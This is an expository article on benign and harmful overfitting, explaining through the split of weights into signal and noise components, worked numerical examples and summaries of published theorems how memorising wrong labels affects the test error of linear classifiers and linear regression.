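# Benign and non-benign overfitting: how the part of a network that memorises wrong labels determines its test error

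## Wrong labels, perfect fit and test error

Benign overfitting occurs when a machine-learning model fits every example in its training data, including the wrongly labelled ones, and still predicts new data about as well as any model could. In other cases, fitting the wrong labels makes predictions worse, as statisticians long expected, since the model learns the errors along with the pattern. Whether this happens, and how much worse the predictions get, depends on how the model's weights (the adjustable numbers set during training) store the wrong labels.

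Wrong labels are common enough to matter in practice. Labelling a large data set is expensive. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) point out in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* that crowdsourcing lowers the cost but can introduce many errors. A network that can memorise its whole training set may then fit these errors instead of the underlying pattern.

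In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that networks can fit even random labels perfectly. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained standard image networks on it. An Inception network, a common design for image recognition, still reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training set, but it scored 9.78 per cent on test images, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted its training set perfectly, and it scored 85.75 per cent on the test images. Zhang and colleagues then varied the share of labels they corrupted. At every level the networks fitted the training set perfectly, while test error rose steadily towards the 90 per cent expected from guessing. So networks that perfectly fitted partly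 wrong labels had still learned a good deal from the correct ones.

Classical learning theory does little to explain this. Its main guarantee is that training error and test error stay close together when a class of models has low capacity, which roughly means that it can fit only a limited range of labellings. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* why the random-label result rules out an explanation based on this guarantee. If training had somehow confined the networks to a low-capacity class, their high test error on random labels would have come with high training error, but their training error was almost zero. Wrong labels also create a simpler obstacle. Suppose that a random share p of the labels is wrong in both the training data and the test data. No classifier can get its error on such test labels below p, but a model that interpolates,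 meaning that it fits every training example, right or wrong, has zero training error. The gap is therefore at least p however much data one collects. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from the random-label experiment that deep networks may generalise perfectly well, but that an explanation must include something beyond their architecture, such as the geometry of the data or the training algorithm.

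Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) named benign overfitting in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. They asked when a linear rule can fit all the noise in its training labels without losing accuracy. They found that the inputs must vary slightly in many directions that hardly matter for prediction, because the rule can then use those directions to fit the noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues follow Curth in preferring the term "benign interpolation", because "overfitting" already implies bad prediction, which makes "benign overfitting" sound like a contradiction.

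### Two things called noise

The literature uses "noise" for two things. In a training set of cat and dog photographs, a cat labelled "dog" is an example of label noise, which means wrong labels in the training data. The sofa behind the cat and the grain of the picture are input noise, the part of an input that carries no information about its label. Every photograph has input noise, including the correctly labelled ones. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes both kinds in its definition of the data. The label flips with probability p, and a random vector separately fills the part of the input that does not show the class pattern.

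A model may have to use noise in its inputs to fit a wrong label. Suppose each input has three coordinates. The first is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the other two are noise. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the products to get a score, then predicts "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The weights (2, 0, 0) classify every animal correctly. Now suppose the cat at (1, 0.6, −0.8) is labelled "dog", so its score has to fall from 2 to, say, −1. Changing only the first weight would give every other cat a score of −1 too, so the weights on the noise coordinates have to change. The weights (2, −1.8, 2.4) give the mislabelled cat a score of 2 − 1.08 − 1.92 = −1.

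A new cat's score depends on its input noise. For a cat at (1, −0.8, −0.6), the two added terms cancel and the score is still 2. A cat at (1, 0.8, −0.6) has input noise much like that of the mislabelled cat. Its score is −0.88, so the classifier labels it a dog.

Much of the theory studies a larger version of this toy. Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension*, write an input as

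x = √γ·y·v + √(1−γ)·**n**

Here y is the true label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and v is the signal direction, a fixed vector of length 1. The input noise **n** (in bold to distinguish it from n, the number of training examples) is a random vector at right angles to v that differs for each input. It is Gaussian, scaled so that its length is close to 1 when the input dimension d is large. The squared length of x is then close to γ + (1 − γ) = 1, and the signal strength γ is the share of it that lies along v. Of the n training examples, k have flipped labels. If each label flips independently with probability p, as in the definition of Kou and colleagues, k is about pn.

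In this data model, all inputs with true label +1 have the same signal part, √γ·v, so a correctly labelled one and a wrongly labelled one differ only in their input noise. Any model, linear or not, that gives them different outputs must therefore rely on that noise.

For a linear classifier one can say how much the input noise has to contribute. Split the weight vector as w = a·v + z, where the number a is the signal component and the vector z, at right angles to v, is the noise component. Write ŷᵢ for the recorded label of example i, and ⟨z, **n**ᵢ⟩ for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. If every example must have a score of at least 1 on the side of its recorded label, then

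- for a correctly labelled example, √(1−γ)·ŷᵢ⟨z, **n**ᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 − √γ·a;
- for a flipped example, √(1−γ)·ŷᵢ⟨z, **n**ᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 + √γ·a.

Increasing a makes the correctly labelled examples easier to fit and the flipped ones harder. The better the classifier has learned the true pattern, the more z must contribute to override it on the flipped examples.

### Error against true labels and against noisy labels

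Researchers report test error in two ways. Karhadkar, George and colleagues use clean test error, which is the probability of misclassifying a fresh input, judged by its true label. Kou and colleagues judge predictions by test labels that flip with probability p, as the training labels do.

Converting one figure into the other takes two steps. Call the clean test error e. With probability 1 − e the prediction matches the true label, and it then counts as wrong only if the test label has flipped, which adds p(1 − e). With probability e the prediction misses the true label, and it counts as wrong only if the test label has not flipped, which adds (1 − p)e. Together:

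error on noisy test labels = p + (1 − 2p) × clean test error

With a flip probability p = 0.1 and a clean error of 0.05, the error on noisy labels is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. A perfect classifier has an error of 0.1 on noisy labels, and a coin toss has an error of 0.5 on either clean or noisy labels. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) uses a formula of the same form to relate the probabilities that an input has the label +1 before and after flipping. Both formulas assume two classes and the same flip probability for every input. They do not apply to the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, where a corrupted label was drawn at random from ten classes and could be correct by chance.

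Kou and colleagues prove that, depending on the data, their network's error on noisy labels is either at most p plus a very small term or at least p + 0.1. By the identity, the clean error is close to zero in the first case and at least 0.1/(1 − 2p) in the second, which is 0.125 at p = 0.1.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort learning methods by what happens to test error as the number of training examples grows without limit. In regression, where the label is a number instead of a class, the corresponding measure is risk, the expected squared error, and excess risk is the amount by which it exceeds the lowest risk possible. For interpolating methods, with two classes and inputs that determine their true labels, the scheme looks like this:

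| Type of overfitting | Clean test error (two classes) | Regression | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | goes to 0 | excess risk goes to 0 | kernel smoothing with a kernel that is infinite at each training point |
| Tempered | settles between 0 and 1/2 | excess risk settles at a positive, finite value | copying the label of the nearest training example |
| Catastrophic | goes to 1/2 | risk grows without bound | a polynomial of high enough degree to pass through every point |

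The nearest-neighbour rule shows how tempered overfitting arises. With enough data in a fixed number of dimensions, the nearest training example almost always has the same true label as the new input, but its recorded label is wrong with probability p. The rule copies the recorded label, so its error on clean labels approaches p. Its error on noisy labels approaches p + (1 − 2p)p, which is 0.18 at p = 0.1, nearly twice the best possible error of 0.1. Mallinar and colleagues also found tempered overfitting in image networks trained to a perfect fit, and found all three types of overfitting among kernel methods.

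Non-benign, or harmful, overfitting includes both tempered and catastrophic overfitting. In both, the model interpolates noisy data and its clean test error stays above a positive constant. The broader term is useful because many proofs show only that such a constant exists, which rules out benign overfitting but does not establish whether the overfitting is tempered or catastrophic. Karhadkar, George and colleagues also require in their definitions that the share of flipped labels, k/n, not shrink to zero as n grows. Otherwise, overfitting could count as benign merely because almost none of the training labels were wrong.

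Whether overfitting is benign can also depend on whether the input dimension d grows with n. Most proofs of benign overfitting let d grow, while Mallinar and colleagues hold it fixed. One author can therefore call a kind of network benign and another call it tempered, and both can be correct.

### Which perfect fit training finds

A large network usually has far more weights than training examples, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. These settings give different predictions on new inputs, and the training procedure determines which one the network reaches.

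Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits its examples. Gradient descent repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Two losses are standard in this field, and both depend on an example's margin u. The margin is the example's recorded label times its score, and it is positive when the model fits the label. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), is zero once the margin reaches 1, so an example influences the weight updates only while its margin is below 1. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)), never reaches zero, so gradient descent can keep enlarging the weights indefinitely.

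Unlike a linear classifier, a network applies an activation function to each neuron's weighted sum s. The most common one, ReLU, outputs max(0, s), which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Leaky ReLU outputs max(s, αs) for some α between 0 and 1, which multiplies negative sums by α instead.

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to end at one perfect fit rather than another, even though no term in the loss favours that fit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved the best-known case in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. When some linear classifier fits all the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the weights towards the direction of the max-margin classifier. This classifier is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and it leaves the widest gap between the two classes.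 The direction converges very slowly and keeps changing long after training error has reached zero.

The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that some perfect fits generalise well and others do not, and it relies on standard theorems by which a large margin implies good generalisation. These theorems cannot explain good generalisation when the data contain wrong labels, because no bound on the gap between training and test error can then fall below p. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally to explaining benign overfitting by a preference for "simple" fits, such as those with small weights. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) give counterexamples in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*. They prove that in a fixed number of dimensions, and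 for a range of smoothness measures, even the smoothest functions that pass through noisy data overfit harmfully.

What remains is to examine the fit that training picks and ask how large its noise component is, and what that component does to a fresh input. For a linear classifier in the data model above, the true label times the score of a fresh input is

y⟨w, x⟩ = √γ·a + √(1−γ)·y⟨z, **n**⟩

and the classifier errs when this is negative. The first term is the same for every input. The second is as often negative as positive, because a fresh **n** has no connection with the training examples from which z arose. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) states the resulting criterion for a linear model of this general kind: classification is benign exactly when the contamination is small relative to the signal that survives.

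The effect of z on test error depends on the dimension d as well as on the length of z. When γ is small, the second term has a typical size of about the length of z divided by √d. A noise component of length 10 then shifts the score of a fresh input by about 0.01 in a million dimensions and by about 1 in a hundred dimensions. If the signal term is 0.5, the first shift almost never changes the answer, while the second makes the classifier wrong on roughly three inputs in ten.

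## A linear classifier: the split and the test error in full

When the input noise is Gaussian, the split w = a·v + z gives the exact clean test error of a linear classifier. The score of a fresh input times its true label is √γ·a + √(1−γ)·y⟨z, **n**⟩, where only the second term varies. That term is Gaussian because it is a weighted sum of Gaussian coordinates. The noise **n** has variance 1/d in every direction perpendicular to v, so ⟨z, **n**⟩ has mean zero and variance ‖z‖²/d, where ‖z‖ is the length of z. The product of score and label therefore has mean √γ·a and standard deviation ‖z‖·√((1−γ)/d).

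Let t be the number of standard deviations between this mean and zero, below which the classifier errs, and let Φ(u) be the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is below u. Then

clean test error = Φ(−t), with t = √(γd/(1−γ)) · a/‖z‖

At t = 0 the error is one half. It is 0.16 at t = 1, 0.023 at t = 2 and about three in ten million at t = 5. Karhadkar and colleagues, whose data model this is, work with bounds instead of the exact value: for positive a, the error is at most exp(−t²/2) and at least 1/2 − t/√(2π). (The proof outline in their main text leaves the factor a out of the mean, but the lemma in their appendix includes it.)

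The formula holds for any linear classifier, however it was trained, because it relies only on the fresh input being independent of the training data. Doubling all the weights doubles both a and ‖z‖ and changes no prediction, so only their ratio matters. But the ratio is multiplied by a factor that depends on the signal strength and the input dimension, which can be far below or far above 1.

### What makes the noise component long, and what limits it

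Recall that every flipped example requires √(1−γ)·ŷᵢ⟨z, **n**ᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 + √γ·a. To turn this condition into a length, treat the input-noise vectors of the n training examples as orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. This is a good approximation when d is much larger than n. In 10,000 dimensions, for instance, two independent noise vectors have an inner product of about 0.01. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of z's inner products with orthonormal vectors add up to at most ‖z‖². Summing over the k flipped examples gives

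‖z‖² ≥ k(1 + √γ·a)²/(1−γ)

So fitting the wrong labels requires a minimum ‖z‖, which rises with a. Substituting this minimum into the error formula gives t < √(d/k), so a linear classifier that fits k flipped labels cannot have a clean test error below Φ(−√(d/k)). This lower bound is negligible with 10 flipped labels in 10,000 dimensions, but it is about 0.02 when d = 4k.

Fitting the labels puts no upper limit on the part of w at right angles to v. If a vector u is at right angles to v and to every training input, adding it to w doesn't change any training score, so the fit is still perfect. But a new input almost always has some component along u, so the test error approaches one half as u gets longer. There are d − n − 1 independent directions like this, which is nearly all of them when d is much larger than n. The max-margin classifier has no component in any of these directions, because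 removing one would shorten the weight vector without changing the fit. Gradient descent from zero weights also adds nothing in these directions, because each step adds multiples of training inputs.

Karhadkar and colleagues use this to get a numerical upper bound on the length of the max-margin classifier. They construct two classifiers by hand that each give every example a margin of at least 1, so the max-margin classifier cannot be longer than either.

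- One uses the signal. It sets a = 1/√γ, which gives every correctly labelled example a margin of 1 and every flipped example a margin of −1. A noise component then adds 2 to the margins of the flipped examples and nothing to the others. With orthonormal noise the squared length is 1/γ + 4k/(1−γ).
- The other ignores the signal and memorises all n labels from the input noise. Its squared length is n/(1−γ).

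For n = 100 and k = 10, the lengths at γ = 0.1 are 7.4 for the classifier that uses the signal and 10.5 for the one that ignores it. At γ = 0.0001 they are 100 and 10. When the signal is that weak, using it requires a very large a, so the classifier that memorises everything is much shorter.

The cap also keeps a from being too small. Suppose √γ·a were below 1/2. Then z would have to contribute at least another 1/2 to the margin of every correctly labelled example, and ‖z‖² would have to be at least (n−k)/(4(1−γ)). If n is large enough compared with both k and 1/γ, this exceeds the cap, so the max-margin classifier cannot fit the correct labels by memorisation alone and must use the signal.

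### A worked example

With orthonormal noise one can find the max-margin classifier exactly. Write s = √γ·a for the amount that the signal adds to the margin of a correctly labelled example and subtracts from the margin of a flipped one. For a given s, the shortest possible z supplies exactly the missing 1 − s to each correctly labelled example and 1 + s to each flipped one. The squared length of the whole weight vector is then

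‖w‖² = s²/γ + [(n−k)(1−s)² + k(1+s)²]/(1−γ)

The first term is a² and the second is ‖z‖². Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

s = (n−2k)/(n + (1−γ)/γ)

The numerator is n − 2k because each flipped example cancels the contribution of one correctly labelled example. The table gives the solution for 100 training examples, 10 of them flipped, in 10,000 dimensions.

| Signal strength γ | Signal component a | Length of z | t | Clean test error |
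|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 | 2.3 | 9.4 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 5.6 | about 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 12.2 | below 10⁻³³ |

All four classifiers fit all 100 labels, including the 10 wrong ones. From the top row to the bottom, the noise component shrinks by about a third, while the test error falls from nearly 50% to almost zero. The ratio of a to the length of z does not explain the difference either. It is 0.56 at γ = 0.01 and 0.36 at γ = 0.1, yet the error is lower at γ = 0.1 because a larger share of each fresh input lies along the signal direction.

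If d rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000 while γ stays at 0.001, the error falls from 0.22 to about 6×10⁻¹⁵. Neither s nor ‖z‖ depends on d in the formulas above, so a is still 2.3 and z still has length 9.4, but t grows tenfold, to 7.7. The classifier has memorised the same wrong labels with weights of the same size, but memorising them now causes almost no test error. This is because z lies entirely in the 100 directions of the training examples' input noise. A training example overlaps fully with its own direction however large d is, so the memorised label still fits. A new input spreads its noise over all d directions, so less of it falls on those 100 when d is larger.

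The error is much lower than low-dimensional intuition suggests. The inputs of one class lie close to a sphere, and in the row for γ = 0.01 the boundary between the two predictions cuts that sphere at a distance of only 5.6 per cent of the radius from its centre. In three dimensions, such a cut would leave 47 per cent of the surface on the wrong side. In 10,000 dimensions, it leaves about one part in a hundred million. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, explain this with the "blow-up" lemma, a standard result about high-dimensional spheres. By this lemma, any half of the surface and a thin band around its edge together contain almost the whole surface.

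A long noise component z does not necessarily mean that many labels are wrong. At γ = 0.0001 (the top row), the classifier has learned little of the signal and has memorised right and wrong labels alike. The ten flipped examples account for 10 per cent of ‖z‖², the same as their share of the data, and the rest comes from correct labels that the classifier could not predict from the signal. At γ = 0.1, the classifier can predict most of the correct labels from the signal, and the flipped examples account for 83 per cent of ‖z‖².

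### Weak signals and the 1/√(nd) threshold

The exact solution becomes simple when γ is much smaller than 1/n. The term (1−γ)/γ then dominates the denominator of s, so s is about γ(n−2k), and ‖z‖ is about √n. This gives

t ≈ γ√(nd)·(1 − 2k/n)

The test error starts to fall clearly below one half when γ reaches about 1/√(nd). For 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, this threshold is 0.001, where the approximation gives t = 0.80, close to the exact value of 0.77. In 1,000,000 dimensions the threshold drops to 0.0001, so a signal strength of 0.001 is ten times the threshold.

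The threshold comes from averaging. When the signal is weak, the max-margin classifier is close to a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its recorded label. The signal parts of the inputs all lie along v, so they add up in proportion to n − 2k. The noise parts point in unrelated directions, so their sum has a length of only about √n. More examples therefore help even when each one contains very little signal. Wrong labels reduce the signal's sum, but only mildly. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, t falls by a fifth.

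*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves a general form of this for nearly orthogonal data. Suppose all inputs have the same length, and their squared length is at least q times n times the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs, with q at least 3. The max-margin classifier is then a weighted sum of the training inputs times their labels, where all the weights are positive and the largest is at most 1 + 2/(q−2) times the smallest.

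In the worked example, where two inputs have an inner product of γ or −γ, the ratio is within the bound of Frei and colleagues at γ = 0.001. There q is 10, the bound is 1.25, and the exact ratio, (1+s)/(1−s), is 1.16, so a flipped example gets only slightly more weight than a correctly labelled one. At γ = 0.1 the inputs are no longer nearly orthogonal, so their result does not apply, and a flipped example gets 6.5 times the weight of a correctly labelled one.

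### Strong signals and the limit set by wrong labels

When γ is much larger than 1/n, s approaches 1 − 2k/n and (1−γ)‖z‖² approaches 4k(1 − k/n). The error formula then gives

t ≈ √(d/k)·(1 − 2k/n)/(2√(1 − k/n))

which is roughly √(d/k)/2 when only a small share of the labels is wrong. The signal strength has dropped out. For 10 flipped labels among 100 in 10,000 dimensions, t cannot rise above 13.3, and the row with γ = 0.1 has already reached 12.2. A stronger signal hardly helps after that, because each flipped example starts with a margin close to −1 and z has to add nearly 2.

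When all labels are correct (k = 0), there is no such limit. The exact solution becomes t = γ√(nd)/(1−γ), which keeps growing as the signal gets stronger. The two cases are similar below γ = 1/n and differ above it.

Hashimoto and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. They train one max-margin classifier on only the correctly labelled examples and another on only the flipped examples. They show that with orthogonal noise, the classifier for the full data is, after rescaling, a weighted average of these two. When the signal is weak, the weights are 1 − p and p, which are the two groups' shares of the examples. As the signal gets stronger, both weights approach one half. In the worked example at γ = 0.1, the classifier trained on the ten flipped examples already has 42 per cent of the weight.

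The two classifiers point in opposite directions along v, so their signal parts then nearly cancel, and w turns away from the signal direction. The cosine of the angle between w and v falls from 0.49 at γ = 0.01 to 0.34 at γ = 0.1. Overfitting can still be benign, because some of the signal component remains and a fresh input has a strong signal for it to act on.

Benign overfitting describes what happens as n grows, so no single row of the table counts as an example of it. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* uses a definition in which the dimension and the signal may change with n, and the outcome depends on how they change. Suppose a tenth of the labels are wrong and d = n².

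- If γ = 1/n, t grows like √n and the error goes to zero, so overfitting is benign.
- If γ = 1/√(nd), which here is n^(−3/2), t settles at 0.8 and the error at 0.21. This is tempered overfitting, and the error would settle higher with more wrong labels.
- If γ = 1/d, t goes to zero and the error to one half, which is catastrophic.

### Theorems for more general data

The worked example assumes exactly orthonormal noise. Karhadkar and colleagues prove a linear theorem without this assumption, as a step towards their result on leaky ReLU networks. Their theorem requires d to be only a constant multiple of n. With that many dimensions, the matrix whose rows are the noise vectors has singular values between two positive constants, so it stretches or shrinks the relevant vectors only by bounded factors. The arguments about the minimum and maximum length of z then still hold, with different constants.

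The theorem bounds the max-margin classifier's clean test error in two ranges of γ. If γ is at least of order 1/k and k is at most a small fraction of n, the error lies between exp(−C₁d/k) and exp(−C₂d/k) for positive constants C₁ and C₂. As expected in the strong-signal limit, these bounds do not depend on the signal strength. If γ is at most of order 1/d, the error is at least 1/2 − √(Cdγ), which is close to one half when γ is much smaller than 1/d. The threshold at 1/√(nd) falls between these ranges, where the theorem gives no bound.

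A dimension proportional to n is enough for these bounds but not for benign overfitting in the strict sense. If d and k both grow in proportion to n, then d/k and both exponentials stay fixed, so the error may be tiny but does not go to zero.

In earlier work on nearly orthogonal data, Chatterji and Long (2020, *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*) studied inputs of the form yμ plus noise, where the vector μ carries the signal and the noise has a variance of about 1 in every coordinate. Rescaling the inputs of the data model above gives this form with ‖μ‖² = γd/(1−γ), or about γd for small γ. They proved that the error of the max-margin classifier on noisy test labels is at most p + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d), where c is a positive constant. In terms of γ, the exponent is about −cγ²d. The bound also holds for non-Gaussian noise with similarly thin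 tails, and when an adversary chooses a limited number of labels to corrupt.

Chatterji and Long compare the irrelevant coordinates to slack variables. In a support vector machine that tolerates mistakes, a slack variable lets one example miss its margin without forcing a change in the rest of the classifier. In high dimensions, an example's own input noise plays a similar role, because the classifier can use it to fit a wrong label while treating other inputs almost the same. In the central step of their proof, they show that no single example ever dominates training, so a few wrong labels cannot determine the direction of the weights.

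Their theorem requires d to be at least of order n² log n and at least of order n‖μ‖². The second condition restricts the theorem to weak signals, with γ at most of order 1/n.

The max-margin classifier usually has no explicit formula, because only some of the examples, called support vectors, have a margin of exactly 1, and we don't know in advance which ones. In the worked example, all 100 are support vectors. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, proved that this happens with high probability for Gaussian data in enough dimensions. It remains true when labels flip at random, provided that the noise is equally strong in every direction and d satisfies a stricter condition. When every example is a support vector, the max-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector whose scores equal the recorded labels exactly. This is the solution of minimum-norm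 regression, which has a formula. Gradient descent therefore converges to the same direction whether it uses the logistic loss or the squared error.

For noisy labels these two papers left the strong-signal case open. Intuition says that it should be the easy one, but the wrong labels make it harder to analyse, since w turns away from v as the signal grows. Hashimoto and colleagues settled it in 2025. When the noise is equally strong in every direction, their bound for the error on noisy test labels is, in the notation used here and for small γ,

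p + C/(1−2p)² · [ pn/d + 1/(γd) + 1/(γ²nd) ]

The last term in the brackets dominates when the signal is weak, and the first dominates when it is strong. The middle term is the geometric mean of n/d and the last term, so for a fixed flip probability it never matters much. The worked example follows the same pattern. Up to factors that depend only on the share of wrong labels, 1/t² is about 1/(γ²nd) when the signal is weak and about 4k/d when it is strong. In both the bracketed expression and the example, the change happens when γ is of order 1/n.

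The theorem for noisy labels requires the noise vectors of the training examples to be nearly orthogonal to one another and to μ. It also requires ‖μ‖ to exceed a constant that grows as p approaches 0 or 1/2. The requirements on dimension differ between weak and strong signals, but together they place no upper limit on signal strength itself.

Hashimoto and colleagues also proved when overfitting is benign and when it is not, assuming Gaussian noise of comparable strength in every direction, a fixed flip probability and d much larger than n². It is benign if ‖μ‖ is much larger than (d/n)^(1/4), and not benign if ‖μ‖ is of that order or smaller. Since ‖μ‖² is about γd, this is the threshold γ = 1/√(nd) from the worked example. Chatterji and Long's bound becomes small only when γ is well above 1/√d, because its exponent lacks a factor of n. For 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, 1/√(nd) is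 a signal strength of 0.001 and 1/√d is 0.01.

The word "universality" in their title refers to the input noise, which need not be Gaussian or have thin tails. They build it from independent coordinates with slightly more than two finite moments, so very large values can be fairly common, and they let its overall length vary between inputs. This generality requires a higher dimension d. When the variation in length is bounded and the noise is equally strong in every direction, their conditions require d of order n³ if the coordinates have four finite moments, and of order n^3.67 if they have three. Simulations in their supplement suggest that benign overfitting fails with fewer than two moments, but they don't prove this.

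The exact formula with Φ applies only to Gaussian noise. For other noise, Hashimoto and colleagues use an inequality that requires only the variance of the noise and bounds the clean test error by roughly 1/(2t²) when a is small compared with ‖z‖. This bound is much weaker. For the row with γ = 0.01, it guarantees an error below about 0.02, while the Gaussian value is 10⁻⁸. The bound still goes to zero whenever t grows without limit, which is enough to prove benign overfitting.

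The number of coordinates can also overstate the effective dimension of the noise. Suppose an input has 10,000 coordinates but nearly all of its noise lies in ten directions. A hundred noise vectors cannot then be nearly orthogonal, and a fresh input will overlap heavily with the directions in which the classifier stored its wrong labels. For noise of unequal strength, Hashimoto and colleagues therefore replace d with a measure computed from the noise's covariance matrix Σ, which lists the variances and covariances of its coordinates. The measure is the sum of the variances divided by the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Σ. It equals √d if all d variances are equal and the coordinates are uncorrelated. If the noise lies almost entirely in ten equally strong directions, it is about √10, however many coordinates the input has.

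### Adding a bias term

These theorems all concern classifiers that predict from the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ alone. In practice, classifiers usually also have a bias term, a constant b added to every score. This is equivalent to giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1 and learning a weight for it. Because all examples share this coordinate, it makes their noise vectors slightly more alike, and the proofs depend on those vectors being nearly orthogonal.

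Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, extended the results of Hashimoto and colleagues to this case and found that benign overfitting still occurs. When the noise is equally strong in every direction, the signal threshold and the required dimension do not change, because the bias term has little effect on the inner products between noise vectors. If each coordinate has variance 1, a noise vector has a squared length of about d, and two noise vectors have an inner product of about √d by chance. The bias coordinate adds only 1 to that inner product, which is small compared with √d when d is large.

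When the noise is concentrated in fewer directions, its total variance may be much smaller than the number of coordinates, and the added 1 has a larger effect. Kondo's theorem then requires a total variance of at least order n²/p in the most favourable case, and more if some inputs can have very little noise. With correct labels and a signal of weak or intermediate strength, the corresponding requirement has no factor of 1/p. With a very strong signal, the bias term adds no requirement.

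The factor 1/p enters because the proof needs the correlations between noise vectors to be small relative to p. Kondo attributes the factor to high label noise, but 1/p is largest when wrong labels are rare. It would be odd if a data set with one wrong label in a thousand needed a hundred times the variance of a data set with one in ten. Kondo notes that all the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that the extra factors may come from the way the proof bounds the correlations.

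## Linear regression: where the noise component points

In linear regression, the learned weights are exactly the sum of a part that comes from the true pattern and a part that comes from the label noise. The recorded label for an input x is now a number, ⟨x, θ⟩ + ε, where θ is the vector of true weights and ε is the label noise, a random error with mean zero and variance σ². Nearly every label is therefore off by some amount, instead of a few labels being flipped.

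Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n training inputs, and let **ε** be the list of their n errors. Of the many weight vectors that fit every label when d is larger than n, gradient descent from zero weights reaches the shortest, the minimum-norm solution:

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(Xθ + **ε**) = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Xθ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹**ε**

The first term is what training would produce from error-free labels, and it equals the part of θ that lies in the span of the training inputs. The second term is the noise component z. It reproduces the errors exactly, since Xz = **ε**, and different errors would change z but not the first term. The two parts are less separate for the max-margin classifier, where flipping labels also changes the signal component a. In regression, however, z need not be perpendicular to θ.

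### Why weak directions can hold noise safely

On a fresh input x, the noise component shifts the prediction by ⟨x, z⟩. To find the average square of this shift, choose coordinates in which the inputs are uncorrelated, and let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along them. If the inputs have mean zero, then

noise cost = λ₁z₁² + λ₂z₂² + λ₃z₃² + …

This is a squared length that weights each direction by its variance. The excess risk also includes a contribution from any part of θ that the first term misses. The two contributions add when averaged over the errors, because the errors have mean zero.

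Suppose all d directions have the same variance λ, and d is much larger than n. The training inputs are then nearly at right angles to one another, and each has a squared length of about dλ. So XXᵀ is close to dλ times the identity matrix, and z is close to Xᵀ**ε**/(dλ), with a squared length of about nσ²/(dλ). Multiplying by λ gives the test error that the noise adds, which is about nσ²/d and doesn't depend on λ. A smaller λ makes z longer, but fresh inputs also vary less along each direction, and the two effects cancel.

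That number must be much larger than n. For Gaussian inputs, noise adds an average of nσ²/(d−n−1) to the test error, which is about σ² at d = 2n and very large when d is only slightly above n.

But when the variances are equal, the first term recovers only about n/d of θ, because the training inputs span only n of the d directions. For the model to also learn the pattern, the pattern must lie in a few directions where the inputs have high variance.

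### Effective ranks

Bartlett and colleagues worked out how the strong and weak directions must be balanced. Their theorem uses two ways of counting the directions that remain after the first j:

- r_j = (λ_{j+1} + λ_{j+2} + …) / λ_{j+1}
- R_j = (λ_{j+1} + λ_{j+2} + …)² / (λ²_{j+1} + λ²_{j+2} + …)

The quantities r_j and R_j are effective ranks. Both equal the number of remaining directions if those directions all have the same variance, and both are much smaller if a few directions account for most of the variance. r_j is never larger than R_j.

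The cutoff j is the smallest index at which r_j is at least a constant times n. Directions up to j count as strong and the rest as weak. If j is itself a sizeable fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ². Otherwise the noise cost is of order

σ²(j/n + n/R_j)

The theorem gives upper and lower bounds of this form, which differ only by constants and a factor that depends on the desired confidence. It assumes the inputs are a linear transformation of independent coordinates with thin tails.

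The term j/n is the usual test error from estimating j coefficients from n examples, and n/R_j is the test error from the noise that ends up in the weak directions.

The weak directions also affect how well the model learns the weights on the strong ones. Let T be the total variance of the weak directions. If there are enough of them, they contribute roughly T times the identity matrix to XXᵀ. The weights on the strong directions are then the same as in ridge regression, which adds T times the squared length of the weights to the training loss. A strong direction of variance λ keeps about nλ/(nλ + T) of its true weight. The model learns almost nothing of θ in the weak directions, so it can predict well only if the pattern depends little on them.

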